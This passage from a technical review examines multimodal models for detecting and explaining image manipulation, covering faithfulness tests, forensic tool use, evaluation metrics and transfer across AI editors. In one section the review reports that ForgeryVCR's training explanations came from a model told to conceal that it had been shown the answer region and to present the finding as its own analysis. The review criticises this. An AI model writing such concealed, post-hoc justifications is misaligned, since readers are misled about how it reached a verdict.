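| SIDA-7B | 0.663 | 0.090 | 0.856 |
| EviDet | 0.705 | 0.385 | 0.540 |

FakeShield's very poor result is probably due partly to its weak detection, because a model that classifies a fake as authentic is unlikely to mention the flaws. SIDA is a fairer example because it detected slightly more fakes than untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, but it mentioned about a third as many of the labelled flaws, and more of its claims had no matching label. In this test, forensic fine-tuning had improved SIDA's verdicts without making its explanations better than an untuned model's. Some unmatched claims may describe real flaws that the annotators overlooked, but that applies to every model in the table.

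A lenient scoring rule can make the same kind of explanation look almost perfect. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports an error rate below 5% for reasons about images, but it counts a whole explanation as correct if at least one of its reasons is valid. If each explanation gave five independent reasons, and each reason had a 50% chance of being invented, only about 3% of explanations (0.5⁵) would count as wrong, so the low error rate is compatible with half the reasons being false. The paper reports that the most common failure was inventing extra artefacts, such as "unnatural textures" in regions without any.

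### Reasons that follow the verdict

The same phrases often accompany right and wrong verdicts. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 3,738 one-sentence reasons from 19 general-purpose models judging 198 portraits, and used a language model to sort them into 15 kinds of cue. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 92.8% accurate, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties, so weak detection alone can't explain the results.

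Excessive smoothness was the most common cue, appearing in 49.4% of the reasons. When models mentioned it, their accuracy was 24.4 points higher than usual on AI-generated portraits but 77.6 points lower on real photographs. Models that classify a face as artificial tend to describe it as smooth, whether or not the classification is correct.

That reversal is partly unavoidable, because any observer who gives smoothness as a reason for "AI" will be wrong whenever the photograph is real. Comparing only "AI" verdicts shows whether the cue adds anything beyond the verdict itself. Those that mentioned smoothness were right 12.2 points more often than those that did not, so the cue carried some information, but much less than a confident sentence about it implies.

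The models' reasons never included uncertainty or intuition, while 49.1% of the human participants said they had relied partly on a feeling. One model correctly flagged an AI portrait but attributed it to StyleGAN2, although ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had made all the fakes. Because the fakes were entirely generated, the study doesn't show whether the reasons would identify the right part of an edited portrait.

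### What would a test of faithfulness require?

Testing faithfulness means changing the evidence that an explanation cites and measuring what happens to the verdict. If P(x) is the probability that the model gives to "manipulated" for picture x, the effect of the cited evidence is

effect = P(x) − P(x without the cited evidence)

An examiner has to compare the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere in the picture, since any change might alter the verdict. For the boat, the examiner could paint in the missing reflection and, as a control, paint a similar patch elsewhere on the lake. If the model's probability of manipulation falls only when the reflection is added, the explanation is probably faithful. If the probability doesn't change, the model may not have used the reflection, or it may have had several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Removing all the cited evidence at once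 helps distinguish these possibilities.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated such a test for ordinary questions about pictures. They extract the visual concepts from a model's explanation, alter them in the image by inpainting, and check whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. On 120 questions, they found substantial gaps between what models cited and what affected their answers.

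The method does not transfer easily to forensics, because inpainting is itself a manipulation. Painting over the boat would add new traces, and a detector could correctly still classify the picture as manipulated because of them. Restoring the original pixels is safer, and is possible when the dataset includes the unedited photograph. But if the editing program rebuilt the whole picture, restoring the area around the boat would still leave some evidence elsewhere.

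The order of the outputs also affects whether the explanation can influence the answer. In one protocol from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the model writes an explanation that mentions only the objects relevant to its decision, then answers with that explanation still in its context, so the text can influence the answer. This is also possible in ForgerySleuth. In SIDA, a separate classifier gives the verdict, so the text can at best describe the evidence the classifier used.

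In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which also uses general images, models sometimes attended to the correct region but described the wrong attribute. A faithful explanation of the boat would have to identify both the boat and the feature that mattered.

### How close have forensic studies come?

EviDet comes closest, because Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of a picture its verdict depends on. Its detector divides the picture into a 32 by 32 grid and gives each patch i an evidence score eᵢ between 0 and 1. The classifier uses a weighted average of the patch features fᵢ, so the scores directly affect the verdict:

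F = Σᵢ (1 + eᵢ) × fᵢ / Σᵢ (1 + eᵢ)

During training, the system also suppresses the high-scoring patches and penalises the detector if its confidence in "fake" doesn't fall enough. Separately, it keeps only those patches and requires the confidence to stay high.

Zhang and colleagues then compared this evidence map with other ways of choosing important patches. The table shows how much the detector's confidence fell when it was given only the chosen patches, and when those patches were removed. A good map should produce a small fall in the first case and a large one in the second.

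| How the patches were chosen | Fall with only these patches | Fall without these patches |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Attention map | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM, a common visualisation method | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| EviDet's evidence map | 0.065 | 0.788 |

The last column is the informative one, because even random patches were enough to keep the detector confident. Removing the patches in the evidence map reduced its confidence much more than removing the same number chosen by any other method. Some of this advantage came from training, which had made the detector depend on its map. The result is still evidence about EviDet, but it doesn't show that FakeShield or SIDA has a comparable map.

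The map also influences the text. At each step, EviDet's language model computes the probability of the next token v twice, once with the evidence map and once with a blank one, then scores the token as

score(v) = log p_map(v) + α × [log p_map(v) − log p_blank(v)]

With α = 1, a generic word that has a probability of 0.30 with or without the map scores log 0.30. A word that has a probability of 0.20 with the map and 0.05 without it scores log 0.80, so it ranks higher. On TriDF, this scoring reduced the share of unsupported claims from 0.726 to 0.540 and raised the share of labelled flaws mentioned from 0.247 to 0.385.

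These experiments show that the map affects both the verdict and the wording, but they don't test whether the sentences describe what is in the highlighted patches. For example, the map could highlight the edge of the boat while the text mentions the sky, and the results for the map would be the same.

Other forensic studies have tested detectors in similar ways. Jing and colleagues found that removing the patches that most supported a face detector's verdict hurt its performance more than removing the same number at random. They also acknowledge that EviStress's explanations are not tied to those patches, so an explanation can be good without reflecting the evidence behind the verdict.

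*Why Fake?* (2026) tests explanations made of learned concepts rather than sentences. It splits a deepfake detector's internal representation into a neutral part and a set of concept strengths, then replaces one picture's concept strengths with another's. The detector's prediction then matched its prediction for the other picture 87.34% of the time, so the concepts affected its decisions.

None of these three studies removed the region that a generated explanation named and then checked whether the verdict changed.

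## Does supplying measured forensic signals close the gap?

Measured signals usually improve the masks, but much of the improvement comes from the specialist component that makes the measurement. They improve the explanations less, because a model that receives a noise map can still misread it. The most detailed evidence comes from ForgeryVCR, whose masks were the best on average in its own comparison. ForgeryVCR gives a language model pictures of the forensic traces, and it also tests what happens when the model has to describe the traces in words.

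### How ForgeryVCR examines a picture

Wang and colleagues built ForgeryVCR on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open MLLM. The model receives a photograph and a one-line request to decide whether it is real and to box any altered regions. Its instructions list four tools: error level analysis (ELA), the Noiseprint++ fingerprint, a Fourier filter and a zoom. The model calls a tool by writing a short command, and a program runs the tool and adds the resulting picture to the conversation. The model then calls another tool or answers. If it answers "fake", it also writes the corner coordinates of one or more boxes, which SAM2 turns into a mask.

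The training prompts describe the Fourier output as a heatmap of high-frequency energy. Unlike an ordinary spectrum, the heatmap keeps the photograph's layout. The team also recolours the forensic tools' raw output, because a vision encoder cannot easily process it directly. The zoom returns part of the photograph without resizing it, so the original pixels are unchanged.

For the lake photograph, the model might call ELA, receive a map with a bright patch where the boat is, zoom in on the boat and output a box. The standard version writes no commentary between these steps. In the paper's examples, the model ran all three forensic tools on a spliced stop sign, but it only zoomed in repeatedly for some small birds in a high-resolution picture.

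### Teaching the model which tool to call

No dataset records which tool an examiner should use on which picture, so Wang and colleagues had to work it out. They trained five simple models on CASIA v2. One received only the photograph, and each of the others also received the output of one tool. They then scored all five on every training picture. For a manipulated picture, the score P is the IoU of the predicted region. For an authentic one, it is the probability given to "real". A tool t counts as useful for a picture if

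P_t > max(P_base, 0.5)

where P_base is the score of the model without tools. Suppose P_base is 0.40 and the scores are 0.70 for ELA, 0.60 for the zoom, 0.55 for Noiseprint++ and 0.45 for the Fourier filter. The first three tools qualify. The Fourier filter does not, even though it beats the baseline, because it falls below 0.5.

The team ranked the qualifying tools by gain and used them to build several training examples for the same picture. This picture would yield six: one with no tool, one with each of the three tools alone, one with ELA and then the zoom, and one with all three in order. The model therefore practises reaching the answer with different numbers of tools. The team discarded pictures on which all five models failed, which removed 22% of the manipulated pictures and 3% of the authentic ones.

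This rule scores the models on the same pictures that trained them, so some of the measured gain may be memorisation. CASIA v2 also has the file-type flaw described earlier, which could make compression history look more useful than it is elsewhere. The finished training examples call ELA 8,389 times on manipulated pictures and 2,502 times on authentic ones.

*Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* uses a stricter rule for its system, ATAR, which has 22 tools. It runs each tool on the edited picture and on the unedited original, and measures how well the map picks out the altered area in each:

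ΔAUC = AUC_edited − AUC_original

If a map picks out the edited area with an AUC of 0.80 in the edited picture and the same area with an AUC of 0.70 in the original, most of its apparent success comes from the scene. The difference between the two scores is the ΔAUC, and the system ignores the tools when none reaches 0.15. The best kind of tool varied widely between collections. Compression tools were best for 75.7% of pictures in AutoSplice but only 1.2% in DocTamper, a collection of forged documents, where noise tools were most often best, at 39.8%.

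### What the reward encourages

After this supervised training, ForgeryVCR goes through reinforcement learning with the three-part reward described earlier, which scores the verdict, the boxes and tool use. The tool-use part, R_tool, adds 0.5 points if the model calls a tool and then succeeds.

The formula for R_tool contains no penalty, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a penalty for unnecessary calls. A model that correctly classifies an authentic picture without calling a tool receives 1.0, and it receives 1.5 if it makes an unnecessary call first. The reward depends on the outcome, so it doesn't measure whether the tool contributed to that outcome. A second or third call adds nothing to the reward, though, which may be why the model called fewer tools as this stage went on.

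The weights matter. Raising the tool weight from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered detection accuracy from 0.826 to 0.782 and IoU from 0.531 to 0.523.

### Forensic pictures compared with written reasoning

The central experiment compares four versions of the system. The scores are averages over eight test sets, without SID-Set.

| Intermediate steps | Detection F1 | Detection accuracy | Pixel F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
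| None | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.481 | 0.436 |
| Written reasoning | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 0.411 |
| Forensic pictures | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.588 | 0.531 |
| Pictures and written reasoning | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.581 | 0.525 |

The model performed better with forensic images but worse with written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that language cannot capture the fine traces of manipulation, so describing them introduces hallucinations.

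However, the rows also differ in which weights were trained. According to the appendix, the first two versions trained only the vision encoder and the projection layer, leaving the language model frozen, while the last two trained everything. A frozen language model has little opportunity to learn how to write forensic reasoning, so the second row is a weak test of that reasoning. The first row is also uncertain, because the same four scores appear in another comparison for a model whose language weights the appendix lists as trained.

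The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since both versions had the same training stages and tools. Adding text lowered detection F1 by five points but IoU by less than one. The version with text produced much worse masks on DSO (0.398 compared with 0.515) but better ones on Coverage, Korus and NIST16.

The quality of the training texts also matters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model, wrote them while the altered region was highlighted in red. It was instructed never to mention the highlight and to write as if it had found the region by its own analysis. When several tools were involved, it had to report that each map in turn confirmed the forgery, and it couldn't write that a map showed nothing. Wang and colleagues justify the highlight by saying that even strong models can't find such faint traces alone. That may be true, but the experiment shows the harm done by these particular texts,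 and more careful ones might do less harm.

ATAR also writes out its reasoning at every turn and still produces fairly good masks. Its reported average pixel F1 on six collections outside its training data is 0.564, six points above TruFor.

### Is generating words the problem?

Generating text could also be part of the problem, whatever the text says. In *MAD-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested the simplest case by comparing two versions of a model. One writes a single word, "REAL" or "FAKE". In the other, a small classifier takes the model's final internal vector and outputs a probability. Both versions used Qwen3-VL-8B, the same 2,400 training pictures and the same LoRA settings.

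| Form of the answer | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generated word | 94.90% | 0.987 | 0.085 | 386 ms |
| Direct decision | 93.10% | 0.980 | 0.045 | 53 ms |
| Direct decision, trained on two extra tasks | 96.44% | 0.994 | 0.019 | 54 ms |

The test used 1,940 pictures from GenImage. Calibration error is the average gap between a system's reported confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

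With the same training, the generated word was slightly more accurate, but the direct decision was faster and better calibrated. Chen suggests that "REAL" and "FAKE" already have meaning for a pretrained language model, whereas the classifier starts from random weights. This is supported by another version, which compared the internal vector with written descriptions of the forensic criteria and reached 96.55%. The gain in the table's last row comes from extra supervision, since that version was also trained to name the picture's category and choose whether to block it.

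Generating a word therefore does not in itself reduce accuracy. The study did not test longer reasoning or masks, so it is unclear whether writing several sentences about a noise map would reduce it. The study does show that changing the form of the answer cannot make up for missing evidence. On compressed face manipulations from FaceForensics++, the direct version's AUC was 0.591, close to chance. Cropping to the face and examining it in smaller patches raised the AUC to 0.784.

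### What the hallucination analysis measured

Wang and colleagues also tried to show that hallucinated text caused errors. A judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, checked whether the model's written reasoning described the photograph correctly, described the tools' pictures correctly, and agreed with the model's answer. Failing any of these checks counted as a hallucination, and the judge flagged 9,881 of 25,588 cases (39%).

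On the flagged cases, accuracy was 0.511 for the version with text and 0.614 for the version without it, and IoU was 0.250 and 0.286, respectively. The paper also reports that the version without text "corrected" 35.2% of the flagged cases, meaning it was right where the version with text was wrong. But its accuracy was only 10.3 points higher, so the reverse must have happened in about 25% of the flagged cases.

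The flagged cases also overlap suspiciously closely with the wrong verdicts. The version with text gave an estimated 4,950 wrong verdicts across all the test sets, based on its overall accuracy, and about 4,800 of these were among the flagged cases. On the cases the judge passed, the accuracy of the version with text works out to about 99%, compared with about 96% for the version without text.

One explanation is that hallucinated reasoning causes nearly every error. Another is that the judge used the answer key, since its prompt included whether and where each picture had been manipulated. The prompt also instructed the judge to grade the descriptions against the images, regardless of whether the verdict was correct. A judge that didn't follow that instruction perfectly would tend to flag the reasoning behind wrong verdicts. Almost any other detector would then do better on the flagged cases,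 because they contain nearly all of the first system's mistakes. Repeating the analysis without the answer key would help separate the two explanations.

### How much do the tools themselves add?

The trace pictures account for only part of the improvement from 0.436 to 0.531. Wang and colleagues trained the full system with different sets of tools.

| Available tools | Detection accuracy | IoU |
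|---|---|---|
| None | 0.756 | 0.436 |
| Zoom only | 0.698 | 0.410 |
| ELA, Noiseprint++ and Fourier only | 0.770 | 0.442 |
| All four | 0.826 | 0.531 |

Nearly all the improvement in the masks came from combining the three forensic tools with the zoom. The tools barely helped without the zoom, and the zoom alone made the masks worse. This is probably because a trace map shows roughly where to look and the zoom then shows what is there. If so, the measurements are most useful for choosing where to zoom in.

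More evidence did not always help. When the model had to call every tool in an arbitrary order, its IoU was 0.390, lower than with no tools. Calling them all in order of their measured gain gave 0.461, and a random selection of tools gave 0.460. Before reinforcement learning and without the zoom, each pair of forensic tools did worse than either tool alone. For example, ELA scored 0.384 and the Fourier filter 0.360, but together they scored 0.338. The paper gives one score for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that an uninformative map can make localization worse.

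*Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026) similarly concludes that the main difficulty is judging how much to trust specialist detectors. Its system uses seven public detectors without any training. Each is accurate for one family of manipulation and unreliable outside it.

### Building the traces into the network

Tool calls are one of several ways to supply measurements. *Propose and Rectify* and *FOCA* combine trace features with the features of the picture, and ForensicsTok adds features from a complete specialist detector. *Evidence-Guided Detection, Localization and Explanation for Text-Centric Image Forensics* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks to find the forgery and a language model to write the report.

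The next table gives the mean IoU of four systems with and without their specialist component. The test sets differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable. *FOCA* is missing because it does not report results without its frequency features.

| System | Without the specialist component | Specialist component without the language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeryVCR | 0.44 | – | 0.53 |
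| Propose-Rectify | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ForensicsTok | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Detector, localiser and report writer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In all three systems that allow the comparison, the specialist component alone does better than the language model alone. Adding the language model raises the specialist's score by 0 to 0.05.

### Checking a proposal against traces

Propose-Rectify, the system in *Propose and Rectify*, first uses a fine-tuned LLaVA to produce two vectors, *a* for the verdict and *s* for the suspected region. Separately, four filters extract traces from the picture: two that isolate noise residuals, an edge filter and Noiseprint++. The system stacks their outputs into a feature map *F*.

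The verdict vector helps to decide which traces matter. An attention step compares it with F and produces a set of weights w_k for each of three scales, from fine detail to wide context. The system then updates both vectors three times:

F_k = σ(w_k) × F

(a_k, s_k) = Attention(query = (a_{k−1}, s_{k−1}), keys and values = F̂_k)

Here σ turns each weight into a number between 0 and 1, and F̂_k is the weighted map after further processing at scale k. A classifier takes the final a, and SAM's decoder takes the final s. The system also multiplies SAM's own features by up to four where they differ from the traces, which helps with edits that have no clear outline.

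The paper describes this as validating the language model's proposal. The updates contain no explicit step that accepts or rejects a proposal, but the traces clearly change the result. Removing the update module lowered IoU from 0.351 to 0.225, and removing the language model lowered it to 0.297. That score, from traces alone, is slightly better than the 0.284 of PIM, the best specialist in the comparison.

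Removing either the update module or the language model reduced detection accuracy by about the same amount, from 0.717 to 0.600 and 0.592 respectively. This is the best evidence in these papers that a language model contributes something a specialist lacks. But the training loss has no term for text, so the system isn't trained to explain how the proposal and the traces fit together.

### Wavelet features in FOCA

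*FOCA* uses a wavelet transform, which splits the picture into four half-size versions and separates smooth areas from fine detail. The system keeps the version with the finest detail, x_HH, and combines it with the photograph x before the language model receives it:

x_f = x + proj(Attention(query = x_HH, keys and values = x))

The values in this attention step come from the photograph, so the fine detail determines which parts of the photograph are emphasised but is not itself added to the features.

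The closest comparison is with SIDA, which also builds on LISA and which FOCA retrained on its own dataset. FOCA had a slightly higher IoU than SIDA on that dataset (0.486 to 0.479) and on Columbia (0.608 to 0.602), but SIDA's was higher on CASIA v1 (0.376 to 0.344). If the frequency features improve the masks, the effect is small.

FOCA's detection accuracy of 96.2% is hard to interpret because the dataset takes its authentic pictures from ImageNet and its manipulated ones from COCO, so a detector could learn to tell the two collections apart. SIDA reached 95.6% on the same pictures without the wavelet features.

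### Borrowing a specialist's features

In ForensicsTok, Xu and colleagues, who are not the FakeShield team, take features from SparseViT, a specialist detector that they keep frozen. At each stage i of the MLLM's vision encoder, they add a weighted mixture of shallow features E_s and deep features E_d:

F̂_i = F_i + FFN(α_i × E_s + β_i × E_d)

F_i contains the encoder's own features, FFN is a small network, and α_i and β_i are weights that depend on the picture. The language model then outputs the mask as a sequence of special tokens, which a pretrained decoder turns into pixels.

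Most of the improvement came from writing the mask as tokens, not from the borrowed features. A LISA-style version with a segmentation token had an IoU of 0.29. Writing the mask as tokens raised it to 0.61, adding SparseViT's features raised it to 0.64, and a gentler training loss for tokens that represent similar masks raised it to 0.68. The gain from mask tokens may be overstated, because SIDA, which also uses a segmentation token, reached 0.44 with the same training data.

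SparseViT's features helped most on copy-move forgeries, where IoU on Coverage rose from 0.47 to 0.57, but on NIST16 they lowered it from 0.40 to 0.38. With features from two weaker detectors, MVSS-Net and PSCC-Net, ForensicsTok scored 0.57 and 0.60, below its 0.61 with no specialist. The team therefore describes the method as a way to use a reliable specialist, not guaranteed to help with every specialist.

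ForensicsTok's IoU was 0.04 higher than that of SparseViT alone, but it took 1.39 seconds per picture, compared with SparseViT's 0.04 seconds. It was also more sensitive to compression than the MLLMs without added traces. At JPEG quality 70, its pixel F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.66, while SIDA's fell from 0.57 to 0.54. ForensicsTok still scored higher, but compression erases some of the evidence that gives it the advantage.

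### Reporting what other networks found

Liu and colleagues built a system for receipts, documents and other pictures full of text, where changing one digit can alter the meaning. It came second in a competition at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2026. A detector first decides whether the picture is forged. If it is, a localiser called DTD draws a heatmap, which the system converts into boxes. A language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the picture, the verdict and the boxes, and writes the report.

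Finally, the system replaces each box that the language model wrote in the report with the most similar box from the localiser, and adds any localiser boxes that the report left out.

| Version | Detection accuracy | IoU | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 93.9% | 0.26 | 0.964 |
| Without the localiser | 99.6% | 0.32 | 0.911 |
| Without overwriting the boxes | 99.4% | 0.50 | 0.910 |
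| Full system | 99.6% | 0.70 | 0.910 |

The full system's IoU is 0.6993, the same as the localiser's own, so the language model adds nothing to localisation. It even loses information, since its own boxes reach only 0.50 although its prompt contains the localiser's boxes. Part of that drop may come from scoring rectangles instead of the localiser's more precise mask.

As with FakeShield, CSS is a poor measure of mask quality. The language model alone produces the worst masks but gets the highest CSS, and moving the boxes does not change the score.

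Overwriting the boxes can also mislead the reader, because the location changes while the language model's description stays the same. If the model describes a blurred date and the localiser's nearest box surrounds the total, the report will attach the comment about the date to the total. Appended boxes come with no forensic reason, only a note that another module supplied them. An accurate mask in such a report is not evidence that the description beside it is correct.

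### Does the model read a trace map correctly?

Edges and textured surfaces look bright under ELA even in untouched photographs, so the model has to judge whether a patch is brighter than its content would explain. The prompt used to generate ForgeryVCR's training texts includes this warning, but it also supplies the altered region and requires an explanation of why the ELA map looks suspicious there. The resulting text may therefore describe an ordinary edge as evidence of forgery.

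The available measurements reveal little about how often this goes wrong. Wang and colleagues' judge graded the descriptions of the tool pictures separately, but the paper reports only the combined result. ATAR's paper reports hallucinated reasoning in 7.2% of the forgeries that the system correctly flagged. That figure excludes authentic pictures wrongly flagged as forged, where a misread map may well have caused the mistake. The paper also reports that a badly chosen tool misleads the model into treating irrelevant highlights as evidence.

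ForgeryVCR's examples show that a model can fail by choosing an unsuitable tool or by misinterpreting a tool's output. Before reinforcement learning, the model applied ELA to a picture with a spliced fisherman, got no clear signal and classified the picture as real. Afterwards, it chose the Fourier filter and located the fisherman with a box IoU of 0.88. In another picture, the noise map was a uniform grey and the model again answered "real", but it found the forgery when it used only the zoom. A blank map may mean that the tool doesn't suit the edit, so it shouldn't be treated as evidence of authenticity. In a third picture, the model received the same two maps before and after reinforcement learning, but its box IoU rose from 0.43 to 0.98, so the maps had been sufficient and the model had become better at using them.

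A correct answer after a tool call doesn't show that the model used the map. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to the test pictures, the Noiseprint++ map turned uniformly grey once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 3, yet detection held up under the much stronger noise mentioned earlier. They suggest that the model switches to visible cues when the maps stop being informative. That would be useful, but an explanation that still cited the noise map would then be unfaithful.

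FOCA's explanations are even harder to check. FOCA learned to reproduce reference texts that Claude wrote from the photograph and the fine-detail picture, and its scores measure how closely its text matches Claude's. No one reports having checked Claude's reading of the frequencies against a measurement. FOCA's language model also receives only the combined features, not the fine-detail picture, so a phrase such as "irregular high-frequency texture" could be stock wording it learned from Claude's texts.

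Swapping the maps would test this directly. An examiner could give ForgeryVCR's text-writing version the lake photograph with an ELA map whose bright patch lies over the pier instead of the boat. If the text still describes a bright patch over the boat, the description isn't based on the map. If the text describes the patch over the pier, it is based on the map, and the examiner can then check whether the verdict and the box also depend on the map.

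## Do the models cope with pictures changed by current AI editors?

Most of the masks and forensic tools described so far depend on an edit leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, but current AI editors often change the rest too. An instruction-based editor, such as Google's Nano-Banana, takes a photograph and a sentence like "add a boat to the lake" and returns a new picture. The user marks no region, and the editor may recompute every pixel, including the shore and sky that the user wanted to keep. The two pictures can then differ slightly almost everywhere, although only the boat matters to a viewer. Detectors trained on older forgeries mostly miss these edits. Training on one editor's output helps a lot with that editor but much less with others, and it improves the masks less than the verdicts.

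### What counts as the altered region?

In collections such as SID-Set, the true mask is the region that the editing program was told to repaint. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, show that such masks include pixels that never changed and leave out others that did, such as the halo around a relit object. Their benchmark, PIXAR, compares the edited picture with the original instead:

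D(x, y) = | I_original(x, y) − I_edited(x, y) |

M_τ(x, y) = 1 if D(x, y) > τ, otherwise 0

D is the size of the change at each pixel, M_τ is the true mask, and τ is a threshold, normally 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Suppose an AI editor adds a boat to a lake photograph of a million pixels. The boat covers 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.30. Its reflection covers another 6,000 and changes each by 0.08. The editor also recomputes the other 984,000 pixels, changing each by 0.02. One detector marks only the boat, and another marks the boat and its reflection.

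| Threshold τ | Pixels counted as altered | IoU, boat marked | IoU, boat and reflection marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 16,000 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The predicted masks are the same in every row, but the threshold decides which detector wins and whether either seems to work at all.

PIXAR also leaves out pictures for which this definition doesn't work. Shang and colleagues align each edited picture with its original and discard the pair if fewer than 2,480 or more than 184,500 pixels changed. The upper limit is about 60% of a typical picture in the collection. They also discard pictures whose changes are scattered across the background. The remaining masks are cleaner, but the benchmark doesn't test models on pictures that an editor visibly redrew from edge to edge.

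*ManipShield* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines the edited region by what a person can see. For its benchmark, ManipBench, trained annotators compared each edited picture with its original and drew boxes around the changes in meaning or appearance that they noticed, ignoring faint changes elsewhere. The lake photograph would get a box around the boat, even if the editor had also made faint changes throughout the sky. But the box would also contain unaltered water, so IoU scores on ManipBench and PIXAR aren't comparable.

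### How accurate are the masks on PIXAR?

PIXAR has about 388,000 training pairs, all made with the editor Qwen-Image, and about 41,800 test pairs made with six editors. The edits include replacing, adding and removing objects, and changing the background, colour, material or pose. Shang and colleagues also trained a detector, also called PIXAR, that builds on LISA and SIDA.

On the test pairs, FakeShield had a cumulative IoU of 0.093. SIDA-7B reached 0.118 after training on the regions given to the editor, and a PIXAR model trained on pixel-difference masks for the same subset reached 0.150. Training on the full set raised this to 0.181, and using a larger model raised it to 0.193. In the paper's text, the gain over SIDA is larger, from 0.069 to 0.149, which does not match the paper's table. The comparison also favours PIXAR, because the test uses the definition of "altered" that PIXAR was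 trained on and the other two were not.

Shang and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 0.05 gives better supervision than 0.1, because the IoU was 0.181 when they trained and tested with the lower value and 0.120 with the higher one. But a lower threshold enlarges the true region, which makes it easier to overlap. At the lowest threshold in the lake example, a program that marked every pixel would get an IoU of 1.

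PIXAR generates a short statement of what changed, such as "The dog was replaced with a different-looking dog", without giving reasons. Giving the text more weight in training raised CSS from 0.51 to 0.75 and left the IoU unchanged at 0.181.

Ten people who drew boxes on a sample of the pictures had an IoU of 0.107, so the edits are hard to see. But the paper's figures for how well people detected the edits can't be right, because a recall of 55.5% and a precision of 22.2% on 500 edited and 500 authentic pictures would mean that people flagged 1,250 pictures when there were only 1,000.

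### Four editors the detector had never seen

PIXAR's training pictures come from one editor. *Simple Domain Generalization for Strong Pixel-Level Image Tampering Detection in Modern VLMs* (2026), a follow-up from the same research group, introduces PIXAR-DG, which keeps PIXAR's architecture but changes the training. It uses a lower learning rate and batches with equal numbers of authentic and edited pictures. The model first trains on 70,000 Qwen-Image edits, with 3,000 Gemini-2.5 edits added only near the end.

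The table gives averages over edits from GPT-Image-2.0, Gemini-3.1, FLUX.2 and Seedream 4.5, none of which appeared in PIXAR-DG's training.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Per-image IoU |
|---|---|---|
| SIDA-7B | 18.1% | 0.163 |
| SIDA-13B | 29.8% | 0.120 |
| PIXAR-7B | 69.6% | 0.159 |
| PIXAR-13B | 59.0% | 0.176 |
| PIXAR-DG-7B | 79.6% | 0.193 |
| PIXAR-DG-13B | 84.0% | 0.222 |

The paper calls the middle column real-versus-tampered accuracy, but it almost certainly covers edited pictures only. The list of test pictures contains 3,977 tampered images and no authentic ones, and some results appear as "accuracy" in one table and "tampered accuracy" in another. Some detectors also score below 3% on pictures from at least one editor. That would be very unlikely if the score included authentic pictures, because a detector that rarely flags anything gets nearly all of those right.

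PIXAR-DG-13B caught 84.0% of the edits, but its false alarm rate is unknown. Shang and colleagues reported both kinds of error for the earlier models on the original PIXAR test. PIXAR-13B caught 66.7% of the edited pictures and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the authentic ones. SIDA-13B caught 42.8% and wrongly flagged 38.0%, so it could barely tell edited pictures from authentic ones.

The masks are much less accurate than the verdicts. PIXAR-DG-13B marked 62% of the altered pixels, but its pixel F1 was only 0.37, which implies a precision of about 0.27. Nearly three quarters of the pixels it marked were therefore unaltered according to the benchmark. The editor may have recomputed some of these pixels but changed them by less than the threshold, so they could carry a real trace of editing and still count as errors.

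The models also rank differently on verdicts than on masks. SIDA-7B caught about a quarter as many edits as PIXAR-7B, yet its IoU was slightly higher. When the researchers trained SIDA and PIXAR-DG on the same small set of pictures, PIXAR-DG caught 66.3% of the edits and SIDA 49.5%, but their pixel F1 scores were close, at 0.299 and 0.284. The new training recipe mainly made the detector better at flagging edited pictures.

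### How well does training on one editor transfer to another?

The same paper trained six detectors, each on edits from a single editor, and tested each detector on edits from all six editors. The table gives the percentage of edited pictures that each detector caught.

| Trained on | Gemini-2.5 | Gemini-3.1 | Qwen-Image | Seedream 4.5 | FLUX.2 | GPT-Image-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 18.9 |
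| Gemini-3.1 | 38.5 | 72.5 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 41.2 | 52.4 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 56.3 | 69.8 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 47.2 | 70.8 | 21.3 | 29.4 |
| FLUX.2 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.4 | 17.9 | 85.5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 20.3 | 21.3 | 45.5 |

Detectors trained on one editor's pictures mostly do poorly on another's. The detector trained on GPT-Image-2.0 caught 0.8% of Gemini-3.1's edits and fewer than half of GPT-Image-2.0's own. The main exception is within a family of editors, where the detector trained on Gemini-2.5 did slightly better on Gemini-3.1's edits than on Gemini-2.5's. The detector trained on Qwen-Image transferred best, but without its false-alarm rate it is hard to know how much of its lead came from flagging more pictures overall.

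Training a detector on edits from several editors helps most when one of them is from the same model family as the editor being tested. A detector trained on edits from Qwen-Image, GPT-Image-2.0 and FLUX.2 detected 27.4% of Gemini-3.1's edits. Replacing GPT-Image-2.0 with Gemini-2.5 raised this to 73.8%.

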